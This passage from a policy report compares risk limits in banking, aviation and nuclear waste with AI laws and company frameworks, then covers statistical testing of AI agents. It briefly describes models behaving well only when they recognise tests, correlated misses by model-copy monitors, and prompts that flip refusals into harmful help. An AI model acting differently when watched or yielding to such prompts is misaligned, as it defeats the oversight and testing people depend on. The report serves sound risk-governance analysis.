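Value-at-risk originally determined both how much capital banks had to hold and how supervisors tested the banks' models. Suppose a bank sells insurance against a market crash. On any day it has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and otherwise earns a small fee. Its 99% value-at-risk shows no loss, because the chance of a crash is below 1%. The bank could sell ten times as much insurance and the figure would still show no loss.

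After the financial crisis of 2007–09, the Basel Committee decided that its market risk rules had a fault. Its *Explanatory note on the minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) explains that value-at-risk ignored losses with less than a 1% probability, which gave banks "perverse incentives" to take rare but severe risks. A known limit on AI harm has the same fault. This is why option E could score 99% despite its 1% chance of 100,000 deaths.

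The revised rules, which the Committee published in 2016, base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst part of the distribution. For the bank that sells crash insurance, the worst 1% of days consists of a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing nothing. The average over that 1% is $900 million. If the bank sold ten times as much insurance, its expected shortfall would rise to $9 billion. (The Basel rules average the worst 2.5% of outcomes, but the method is the same.)

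Expected shortfall would change how a regulator ranks the invented AI options. In the worst 1% of cases, option A causes 100 deaths, option B causes 1,000 and option E causes 100,000, so the order from best to worst is A, B, E. Expected harm ranked B ahead of A because B causes fewer deaths on average. Both measures rank E last, unlike the acceptability rule with a uniform limit.

Expected shortfall is even more sensitive than expected harm to probabilities that nobody can check. In the earlier dispute over the chance of a billion deaths, the two estimates added 10,000 and 100 deaths to expected harm. If the regulator averages only the worst 1% of outcomes, those additions grow a hundredfold, to 1 million and 10,000 deaths.

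Banks face a milder version of this problem, which is why supervisors still count exceptions. They can check every day whether a loss exceeded a stated figure. To check an average over the worst 1% of days, they would have only two or three relevant days a year, and one enormous loss could change the result. *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* reports the mathematician Paul Embrechts's argument that expected shortfall cannot be properly backtested at all. Regulators replied that testing value-at-risk was enough, but Carver, in *Back-testing expected shortfall*, points out that this leaves the tail untested, and the tail was the main reason for switching to expected shortfall.

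Part of the difficulty is mathematical. A statistic is elicitable if some way of scoring forecasts rewards forecasters for reporting its true value. The average is elicitable because, when the penalty is the square of each error, reporting the true average gives the lowest expected penalty. Value-at-risk is also elicitable, with a different penalty, but expected shortfall is not elicitable by itself. *Cutting Edge introduction* explains that this makes it hard to compare two models, although researchers have found ways to test a single one. They have also shown that expected shortfall becomes elicitable if the bank reports it together with value-at-risk.

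The Basel rules use expected shortfall to decide how much capital a bank needs and value-at-risk to check its model. The check is useful because a model that misjudges losses on ordinary bad days will probably misjudge extreme losses too. But even a model that predicts losses on ordinary bad days perfectly can underestimate losses in a crash.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft makers must meet a limit too strict to check by counting failures. American and European rules for large aeroplanes, both numbered 25.1309, require catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance, this means an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight-hour. As at the waste plant, the permitted probability is higher for less severe harm, at about one in ten million per flight-hour for failures classed as hazardous and one in 100,000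 for those classed as major.

A design would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to give 95% confidence that it met the limit. Engineers instead calculate the probability of a catastrophe from smaller failures that are common enough to measure. They list what each system does, work out how it could fail, and draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would lead to a catastrophe.

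Suppose pilots lose control only if three hydraulic systems fail within the same hour, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

Engineers can measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 on a test bench. The weak point is the assumption that the systems fail independently. In 1989 the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems. If a single event could do this once in a million hours, the probability of losing all three would be 1,000 times the limit of one in a billion per hour, however reliable each system was. The rules therefore also forbid any single failure from being catastrophic, whatever its probability, and analysts have to search for causes that could disable several systems at once.

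The calculation also depends on how people respond to a failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a control function that relied on one sensor could push the nose down when it shouldn't. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had classed this as only a major failure in normal flight because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct it. Two crashes killed 346 people. The permitted probability for a major failure is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one, so misclassifying a failure can matter more than an arithmetic error.

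Engineers don't give software a failure probability of this kind, because software has no parts that wear out and a programming error may cause a failure every time a particular situation arises. Aviation regulators instead accept development and testing procedures that are stricter when an error would have worse consequences. The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than it appears, because the method that makes it credible works for mechanical parts such as pumps and valves, not for software.

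The guidance also sets no confidence level like the waste plant's 95%, relying instead on cautious assumptions, engineering judgement and the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic. An outsider can follow the reasoning in a fault tree but can't tell from it how likely the final probability is to be wrong.

### Why separate pass marks don't cap the total

The one-in-a-billion limit came from dividing the total allowed risk among an aircraft's possible catastrophic failures. According to the European guidance, past experience suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these caused by failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs were not to do worse, so all the systems on an aircraft together could cause at most one such accident per 10 million flight-hours. The guidance then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures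 and allowed each a hundredth of that total.

Limits on individual systems cap the total only if someone does this division. Suppose ten AI systems each have a 1% chance of causing unacceptable harm in a year, and each meets a pass mark of 99%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one causes unacceptable harm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%.

If 100 independent systems each have a 99% chance of staying within the harm limit, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 63%. To keep that chance at 1% for ten systems together, the regulator would have to require each to have about a 99.9% chance of staying within the limit.

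If ten systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails depends on how the failures are related. If no two can fail in the same year, it is 10%. If all ten always fail together, perhaps because they are copies of one model with the same flaw, it is only 1%, but the harm is ten times as large. The average number of failures is 0.1 a year in every case. A regulator who looks only at the chance of at least one failure would therefore prefer the systems that all fail together.

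The harms themselves can also add up even if every system stays within its limit, as they do under limits on marginal risk.

A related fault of value-at-risk is that adding up the figures for separate risks can underestimate the total. Suppose a bank makes ten independent loans, each with a 0.9% chance of losing $1 million. The 99% value-at-risk of each loan is zero, so the sum is also zero. But there is an 8.6% chance that at least one borrower fails to repay, so the value-at-risk of all ten loans together is $1 million. Adding up expected shortfalls can't underestimate the total. Here each loan has an expected shortfall of $900,000, so the sum is $9 million, while the expected shortfall of all ten together is about $1.4 million. A regulator could therefore limit total expected shortfall by dividing the cap among firms, although the cap would be much stricter than necessary if their risks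 were independent.

The waste-plant standard avoids the problem because the EPA adds up the releases from all escape routes before comparing the total with the limits. Material could escape in four ways: a drill could bring up waste directly, gas pressure could force out loose solids, contaminated brine could rise to the surface, or brine could seep into a layer of rock above the salt and travel sideways.

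Aviation rules cap the risk per flight-hour, so the total risk grows with traffic. At one accident per 10 million hours, 50 million flight-hours a year would lead to an average of five accidents, and 100 million would lead to ten. Use of an AI system can grow much faster than air traffic, and the number of systems can grow too. A regulator that wanted to cap the total risk would have to review its threshold whenever usage or the number of systems changed.

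### What AI lacks

The EPA can reuse most of its analysis from one application to the next because the salt hardly changes. Even so, when the department asked in March 2024 to add two disposal areas in the same layer of salt, the agency took until July 2025 to approve them. In that time, an AI developer may release several models and may also change an existing model's instructions, tools and safeguards. Evidence about last year's version then applies only partly to this year's.

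The EPA also expects nothing to escape from the waste plant unless someone drills into the waste, so analysts can concentrate on how often people drill, how they seal the holes and what comes up. They agree that these inputs matter, even though they disagree about their values. An AI model may cause harm through fraud, cyberattacks, bad medical advice or uses nobody has thought of, and attackers look for routes the safeguards don't cover. A simulation of four routes could put the probability that harm stays within the limit at 99.9% and be badly wrong because it left out a fifth.

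Aviation's method of multiplying small probabilities would also be hard to apply to AI. Suppose a developer has three copies of a model check every action of an AI agent, and each copy misses 1 dangerous action in 1,000. If their errors were independent, all three would miss the same dangerous action only one time in a billion. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so almost 1 dangerous action in 1,000 might get past all three. Different models might do better, though developers often train them on similar data.

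Banks have a long record of comparable outcomes, and some uses of AI could produce one. Each day, a company that runs a medical chatbot could state the number of harmful answers it expects to exceed on only 1 day in 100. An inspector could have doctors review each day's answers and then count the days that exceeded the stated number, as a bank supervisor does with trading losses. For this to work, the doctors would have to agree on what counts as harmful, and the company would need a reason not to state a very high number. Under the original Basel rules, a bank that overstated its value-at-risk had to hold more capital. The chatbot company would need to face a similar cost, such as a fee that rose with the number it stated.

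This would give the regulator a reliable check on common, moderate harms within a year. A year without a catastrophe, however, is almost no evidence that the annual probability of one is below 1 in 1,000. For catastrophes, the regulator would have to rely on estimates from tests and models, as the EPA does for nuclear waste, but AI has no counterpart to the stable salt beds that hold the waste.

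## How AI laws and company frameworks define acceptable risk

The US standard for nuclear waste specifies a harm, a limit, a probability, a confidence level and an agency that checks the result. As of December 2026, no major AI law, code or company framework has all five. Most describe a harm and let the developer decide how much risk of that harm is acceptable.

### Europe's Code of Practice

The European Union has come closest to defining acceptable AI risk in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) gives these developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) puts the cut-off for these models at 10²⁵ computing operations during training,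 which covered every leading model when the Code came out.

Developers who sign the Code promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must define measurable risk tiers in advance and then compare the estimate with them. Under the Code's Commitment 4 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), they must decide whether the risk is acceptable and, on that basis, whether to go ahead with the model.

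The developer also chooses the tiers. For the main risks, the tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, but including an estimate of risk is optional. A developer can therefore follow the Code without stating the highest probability of harm it would accept.

The Code also requires a safety margin, a gap between the risk the developer has assessed and the most it would accept. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after testing, abilities the tests missed and attackers who get round the safeguards. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, includes "appropriate safety margins" in its template for a company framework based on the Code, but neither the Code nor the template specifies how large the margin should be.

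A company could use a margin in place of a confidence level, γ. Suppose it accepts at most a 5% chance that harm exceeds the limit, and estimates the chance for a model at 2%. The model would still be acceptable if the true chance were two and a half times the estimate. That margin would have been too small at the New Mexico waste plant, where the EPA's inputs made the estimates about four times as large. If past estimates of the same kind had been at most three times too low in 95% of cases, the company could divide 5% by three and accept only estimates below 1.7%. This would give roughly 95% confidence, and the model would fail with its estimate of 2%.

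Margins on capability tests are harder to interpret. A company might add safeguards once an AI model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, even though it expects serious danger only at 60%. The 20-point gap leaves room for error, but nobody can convert it into a probability of harm without modeling who would attack and what they would do.

The Commission can check all this through its powers to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls. These powers begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Any developer may show that it complies with the Act without following the Code.

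### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the three laws' definitions of catastrophic risk virtually identical. California defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

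The figures only determine which risks a developer has to write about, not how much harm is tolerable. The laws set no probability of catastrophe above which a developer must withhold a model. Their only guide to likelihood is the phrase "foreseeable and material", and lawyers could argue about whether it covers a chance of 1 in 1,000.

The laws also require the harm to come from a "single incident". A model that contributed to 40 deaths in each of ten separate attacks, 400 in total, would not have caused a catastrophe in the legal sense. A regulator who took *T* from these laws would have to define *H* as the harm from the worst incident of the year, and would miss harm that builds up gradually.

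Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In Illinois, the framework must include the thresholds they use to identify models whose capabilities could pose such a risk, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These are capability thresholds, and each developer sets its own. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them.

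Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes the Illinois law as the first state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors to assess their compliance. The audits are annual and start in 2028. Cooley (2026) sees a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. But a developer can comply fully with a lax framework. If a developer promises to add safeguards only when a model can design a new pathogen without help, an auditor can confirm that it tested for this ability and acted on the result. A much weaker model might already be dangerous.

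### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

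*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

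The Accord specifies a kind of event, unintended access to computer systems, but not an amount of harm or a probability. Its test for auditors also leaves out misuse, because a model that helps a criminal write a convincing fraudulent email may be working as its designers intended.

### What the companies promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of 12 companies' frameworks by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, found that the three differ in how clearly they describe the harm they want to prevent.

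OpenAI is the most specific of the three. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It also sets a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level if, for several months, it lets researchers make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. But OpenAI doesn't state what probability of severe harm it would accept.

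Google DeepMind links its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, to a "heightened risk of severe harm", but the version of its framework that SaferAI examined defined neither "heightened" nor "severe". In that version, DeepMind set no acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, because it considered the capability levels for that risk exploratory.

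One standard in the policy Anthropic used in 2025 required safeguards that made attackers "highly unlikely" to consistently get dangerous help from a model. Readers could take "highly unlikely" to mean a probability of 5% or 0.1%. Under the policy that replaced it in February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, in which it argues more in words than in probabilities that the remaining risk is acceptable.

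The table compares these instruments with the five parts of the nuclear waste standard.

| Instrument | Harm | Limit on acceptable harm | Maximum probability | Confidence level | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control | Developer sets its own tiers | None; developer estimates the probability | Safety margin of no fixed size | European Commission |
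| California SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None | None; "foreseeable and material" | None | State authorities |
| New York RAISE Act | Virtually the same | None | None | None | State authorities |
| Illinois SB 315 | Virtually the same | None | None | None | State authorities, and independent auditors from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Unintended access to computer systems | None | None | None | Auditors whom the companies hire |
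| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Capability thresholds | None | None | Mainly the company |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm" | Capability thresholds | None | None | Mainly the company |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic harm | Capability thresholds | None; "highly unlikely" in 2025 | None | Mainly the company |

Even when two laws or frameworks give a figure for harm, the figures can lead to opposite decisions. The framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, refers to more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of enabling an attack that kills 200 people, and otherwise causes no deaths. The probability that deaths stay within both the states' figure of 50 and xAI's figure of 100 is 97%, while the probability that they stay below OpenAI's "thousands"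 is 100%. If the required probability were 99%, the model would fail under the states' and xAI's figures but pass under OpenAI's.

### How the frameworks scored

The SaferAI researchers first published their grades in December 2025. They scored 12 frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria. One person scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. Vague promises such as "we may consider" received lower scores than firm ones.

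Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Scores were lower for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%.

The companies did better at describing the harm than at setting a limit on its probability. Meta earned 75% for describing its tolerance in words, because it lists the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent for each kind of risk. No company scored above 10% on the criterion that required a probability as well as a severity. Almost all scored zero for explaining how they had set their tolerance or whom they had consulted.

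The researchers also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. For example, it could follow Anthropic in putting a dedicated executive in charge of risk, but none of the companies has set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe for it to copy.

These grades have limits as evidence. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company that manages risk well but writes little about it would score badly. They checked whether a framework contained a commitment, but not whether the commitment was good. Three of them had helped write the standard used for the grading, which was the risk management framework of Campos and colleagues. SaferAI had also contributed to G42's framework, which came third. The grades also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy. But the finding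 about probability depends little on the researchers' judgement, because anyone can search the frameworks for a maximum probability of severe harm.

The criterion is a little confusing. It calls for a tolerance expressed as severity multiplied by probability, which would cap expected harm. But the researchers marked OpenAI down for not giving an acceptable probability of the harm it calls severe, so they would presumably have given credit for a promise such as "at most a 1% chance of thousands of deaths", which requires at least a 99% probability that harm stays below that level.

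### Whether companies should set risk thresholds

Companies had some reason to avoid naming probabilities. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues set out the arguments on both sides.

They gave three arguments for risk thresholds. A limit on harm protects the public more directly than a limit on capabilities, some of which may turn out to be harmless. A risk threshold also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. If the tolerable chance of 1,000 deaths is the same for cyberattacks and biological weapons, the company can spend its safety budget where the risk is furthest above the limit. And because the threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones.

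Setting a threshold before the result is known also makes it harder to decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Whatever xAI's reasons were, outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had included numbers. With P(*H* ≤ *T*), a company would have to fix both the limit *T* and the pass mark α in advance, since raising *T* can make a failing model pass just as easily as lowering α.

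Koessler and colleagues' main argument against risk thresholds is that the risk is hard to estimate. The record of accidents is short, and nobody has all the relevant knowledge, because companies know what their models can do while governments have intelligence about who might misuse them.

Another objection is that general-purpose AI resembles electricity, which has too many uses for its producers to foresee or answer for. Koessler and colleagues replied that regulators can decide which harms count, perhaps including attacks that a model directly helps to carry out but excluding the effects on workers whose jobs it replaces. Measuring harm over a year fits the business cycle, but someone might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so an annual *H* could leave out one of the harms that worry regulators most.

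A strict threshold also rewards companies for producing low estimates. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each stage of an attack. For a biological weapon, the assessors would estimate how much a model helps with forming the idea and with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the material. No single assessor could then determine the final number. However, small errors multiply, so if each of five assessors underestimates the chance of success at one stage by a fifth, the combined estimate is about a third (0.8⁵) of what it should be.

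The last difficulty is choosing the acceptable level. Most regulators have copied it from other industries, but limits vary widely between industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances that allows a chance of 1 in a million per year. A Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations allows only 1 in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already choose an acceptable level whenever they release a model, without telling anyone what they chose.

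They therefore advise using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds and to inform decisions without dictating them. A company that exceeded its risk threshold might have to run further tests, or notify its board or the regulator, who could hold a veto. These responses suit an uncertain estimate better than an automatic ban does. If a company's estimate of P(*H* ≤ *T*) could easily be wrong by two percentage points, then an estimate of 94% when 95% is required warrants investigation but is a poor reason to cancel a product.

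Other industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable whatever its benefits. Between the two limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the burden of further measures would far outweigh their benefit. An AI regulator could similarly forbid release if the probability of acceptability is below 95%, require further reductions in risk between 95% and 99.9%, and require nothing more above 99.9%. Koessler and colleagues note that critics find this approach vague and think it can stifle innovation.

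Regulators who limit deaths usually set a maximum acceptable likelihood for each of several levels of severity, as the nuclear waste standard does for releases.

Later work has supported the diagnosis but has not settled what to do. In June 2025, experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) favoured quantitative risk tiers, with systematic qualitative modelling where quantification fails. They wanted the tiers to clarify how dangerous capabilities relate to expected harm, the measure that the acceptability rule replaces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. That weakens capability thresholds too, because companies use the same tests to apply them.

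Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies struggle to justify their safeguards when no specific harm scenario connects a capability to its consequences. They also argue that capability thresholds work badly for harms that performance tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. They list how to tie acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem, and classify it as a conflict with established risk management, not just a failure to apply it. They consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under deep uncertainty, and the alternatives largely untested for AI.

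The 2024 recommendation therefore still makes sense for catastrophes. It is less convincing for common, moderate harms, such as bad medical advice, where a company can count errors and correct its estimates. Companies could rely more on risk thresholds for these harms, since the arguments against such thresholds don't imply that all harms should be treated alike.

### Wording that could already hold a probability

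A regulator or company that wanted to use the probability of acceptability would not have to wait for new legislation. A company could adopt this rule, for example: it will release a model only if it is 95% confident that there is at least a 99.9% chance that no incident in the next 12 months kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. (The percentages are invented, and the figure of 50 comes from the state laws.)

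The European Code's wording best suits this kind of threshold. It already requires a company to estimate the probability and severity of harm, specify acceptance criteria and leave a safety margin. The company could write the 99.9% into the criteria, use the 95% to set the margin and keep its capability tiers alongside them. The format is workable, since an earlier METR template based on the Code's third draft described unacceptable risks by the scale and probability of harm. The Commission could not demand these particular numbers under the Code, but it could question a company that gave none.

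The Code could also increase the pressure on companies to make such estimates over time. Its signatories recognise that they will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art. If a reliable way to estimate P(*H* ≤ *T*) became standard, a company that still used labels such as "moderate" to describe its risks would have to explain why.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, allow for the use of a probability. Article 9(5) requires the risk remaining after safeguards to be judged acceptable but doesn't specify how. A technical standard could supply the method. Because these systems make many similar decisions, developers could support the probability with far more data than exists for catastrophes.

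In the United States, a minimum probability that harm stays within an acceptable limit would belong in the framework that each large developer publishes. The thresholds for dangerous capabilities are less suitable for this, because they determine when a model needs attention, not whether it is safe enough. Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, in the version that passed the first chamber, also requires developers to describe how they review the adequacy of their safeguards before deciding to deploy a model. California's law has a similar requirement. In that description, a developer could define "adequate" as a 99.9% chance of no catastrophic incident.

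State enforcement would then give that number some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although the SaferAI researchers note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. The Illinois auditors would have a figure to check. But this also gives companies a reason not to publish a number, since a developer that promises 99.9% and reaches 99% has clearly broken its promise. It could defend almost any result if it promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

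Federal guidance could reduce that problem by giving every company the same pass mark. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must identify federal laws, regulations or guidance documents with equivalent or stricter requirements, and that complying with them can satisfy the state's rules. If an authorized federal agency issued guidance that included a pass mark, Illinois could accept it without amending SB 315. The White House Accord probably wouldn't qualify in its present form because it is voluntary and doesn't impose a requirement.

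The Accord could still be the quickest route to a probability threshold. The six companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they could include a maximum probability that an AI agent breaks into an outside system during a month of normal use. Because a break-in either happens or doesn't, the companies could set *T* at zero and avoid arguing about how much harm is tolerable. They could also count break-ins in their own logs, provided that their monitoring caught them.

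## Estimating the probability of unacceptable harm from an AI system

A company that promises to keep break-ins by its AI agents rare can check whether it has done so by giving an agent thousands of tasks and counting the break-ins. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so their probability has to be estimated using models and expert judgement.

### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system in a fraction *p* of its tasks, and the result of one task tells us nothing about the next. The chance that it finishes *n* tasks without a break-in is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A regulator wants confidence γ that the failure rate is below *p*. It must therefore make *n* large enough that an agent with a rate of *p* or more would have at most a 1 − γ chance of a clean record:

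(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − γ.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(1 − γ). Both logarithms are negative, so dividing by ln(1 − *p*) reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − *p*).

To show with 95% confidence that its probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000, a system must complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure. For a limit of 1 in a million, it must complete about 3 million. For any small limit *p*, the number of tasks is close to 3/*p*. The same calculation gives the 299 clean days for a bank's model and the 3 billion failure-free hours for an aircraft.

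Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of tasks needed only from 30,000 to 46,000, whereas a failure limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tasks.

Systems that meet the limit can also fail this test. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A regulator could allow one failure if it fixed the number of tasks at about 47,000 before testing began. The agent with a tenth of the permitted rate would then pass 92% of the time.

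AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers in testing because they can test thousands of copies of a model at once. Judging the results may cost more than producing them. If reviewers miss a fifth of failures, the developer needs a quarter more tests to compensate.

A failure rate per task still has to be converted into the probability that a year's harm stays within the acceptable limit. Suppose an agent performs a million tasks a year and its failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, which means 100 failures a year on average. If the tolerable limit is 120 failures a year, the agent has about a 98% chance of staying within it. If the limit is zero, it has practically no chance. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has a 99% chance of completing a year without a failure, the developer would need to observe about 300 million tasks without a failure, or 300 years' worth.

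### Why a clean record can mislead

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might write 1,000 situations and reword each one 30 times to reach 30,000 tests. If all the versions of a situation succeed or fail together, the tests amount to only 1,000 independent trials, which support a limit of 3 in 1,000. But rewording sometimes changes the result. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The 30,000 tests are therefore equivalent to more than 1,000 independent trials, but nobody knows how many more.

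The tests also have to resemble real use. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, warned that what people type after release may differ substantially from what testers tried. Attackers deliberately widen this difference. If one prompt in a million makes a model help with a crime, 30,000 random tests will probably miss it, but a criminal who finds that prompt can use it every day and share it with others. The failure rate therefore depends on who uses the model as well as on the model.

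A clean test record also applies only to the version tested, so a developer that updates its agent every month may need to run 3 million new tests each time.

AI models can also recognise when they are being tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop on risk modelling raised this concern. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, which is enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. The developer can't correct for this because it doesn't know what share of the tests the agent recognises. If the agent recognises all of them, more testing won't help.

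### A statistical certificate for AI

Levy and Perl propose that regulators use statistical tests to certify high-risk AI systems before release. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an operating domain, ε, the range of input variations that the system must handle consistently. The developer would then have to show that the failure rate within that domain is at most δ. In the acceptability rule, δ is 1 − α, and any failure, however small, counts as unacceptable harm.

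The authority would have to announce both numbers in advance. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in return for mobility. They argue that engineers can't derive such a number and that developers shouldn't choose it for themselves.

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) is a method for measuring a neural network's failure rate. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. For each copy, the network gives every possible label a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score of any wrong label. The analyst checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and transforms them if they don't. The curve then gives the probability that a wrong label's score exceeds a chosen threshold, which counts as a failure.

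For example, suppose the wrong scores average 10% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a score above 50% counts as a failure. The threshold is four standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve gives a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000. The analyst can calculate this from a few hundred copies, even if none of them failed.

A second method, gRoMA, extends the result from one photograph to a whole category. It draws a random sample of inputs, such as images containing pedestrians, applies RoMA to each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin for sampling error from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. With *n* inputs and confidence γ, the margin is

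√(ln(1/(1 − γ)) / 2*n*).

### The emergency-braking example

Levy and Perl apply the framework to a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They use aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three sources of error: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. They multiply the probability of failure under each condition by how often that condition occurs, and the sum of the results must be no more than one in a billion.

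The paper doesn't give frequencies for glare or scratches, so suppose glare affects 10% of hours, scratches affect 1% and noise is always present. If each source may use a third of the total failure limit, the system is allowed about 3 failures per billion hours of glare, 33 per billion hours with a scratched lens and 0.3 per billion hours of ordinary noise. Rarer conditions get looser limits, so a developer could pass by underestimating how often drivers face the sun.

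The example includes no measured failure rate or sample size, and Levy and Perl call it a proof of concept. They say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples are needed to certify a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. That calculation gives about 2.3 billion billion images, even if every measured failure rate is zero and one image can stand for an hour of driving. With the zero-failure formula, 4.6 billion images would be enough. Because Hoeffding's margin shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the method is practical for a limit of 1 in 100, which takes about 23,000 images, but impractical for one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is conservative and could reject systems that are safe enough.

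RoMA estimates the probability of failure without having to observe one, by assuming that scores follow a bell curve even far from the average. A probability of one in a billion corresponds to a score six standard deviations above the average, while a sample of 1,000 rarely contains a score more than four above it. Suppose the score for 1 altered image in 1,000 comes from a bell curve three times as wide, perhaps because the glare falls on an unusual part of the picture. The chance of a score above the same point is then about 1 in 44,000, and a check on 1,000 images would probably not detect the problem.

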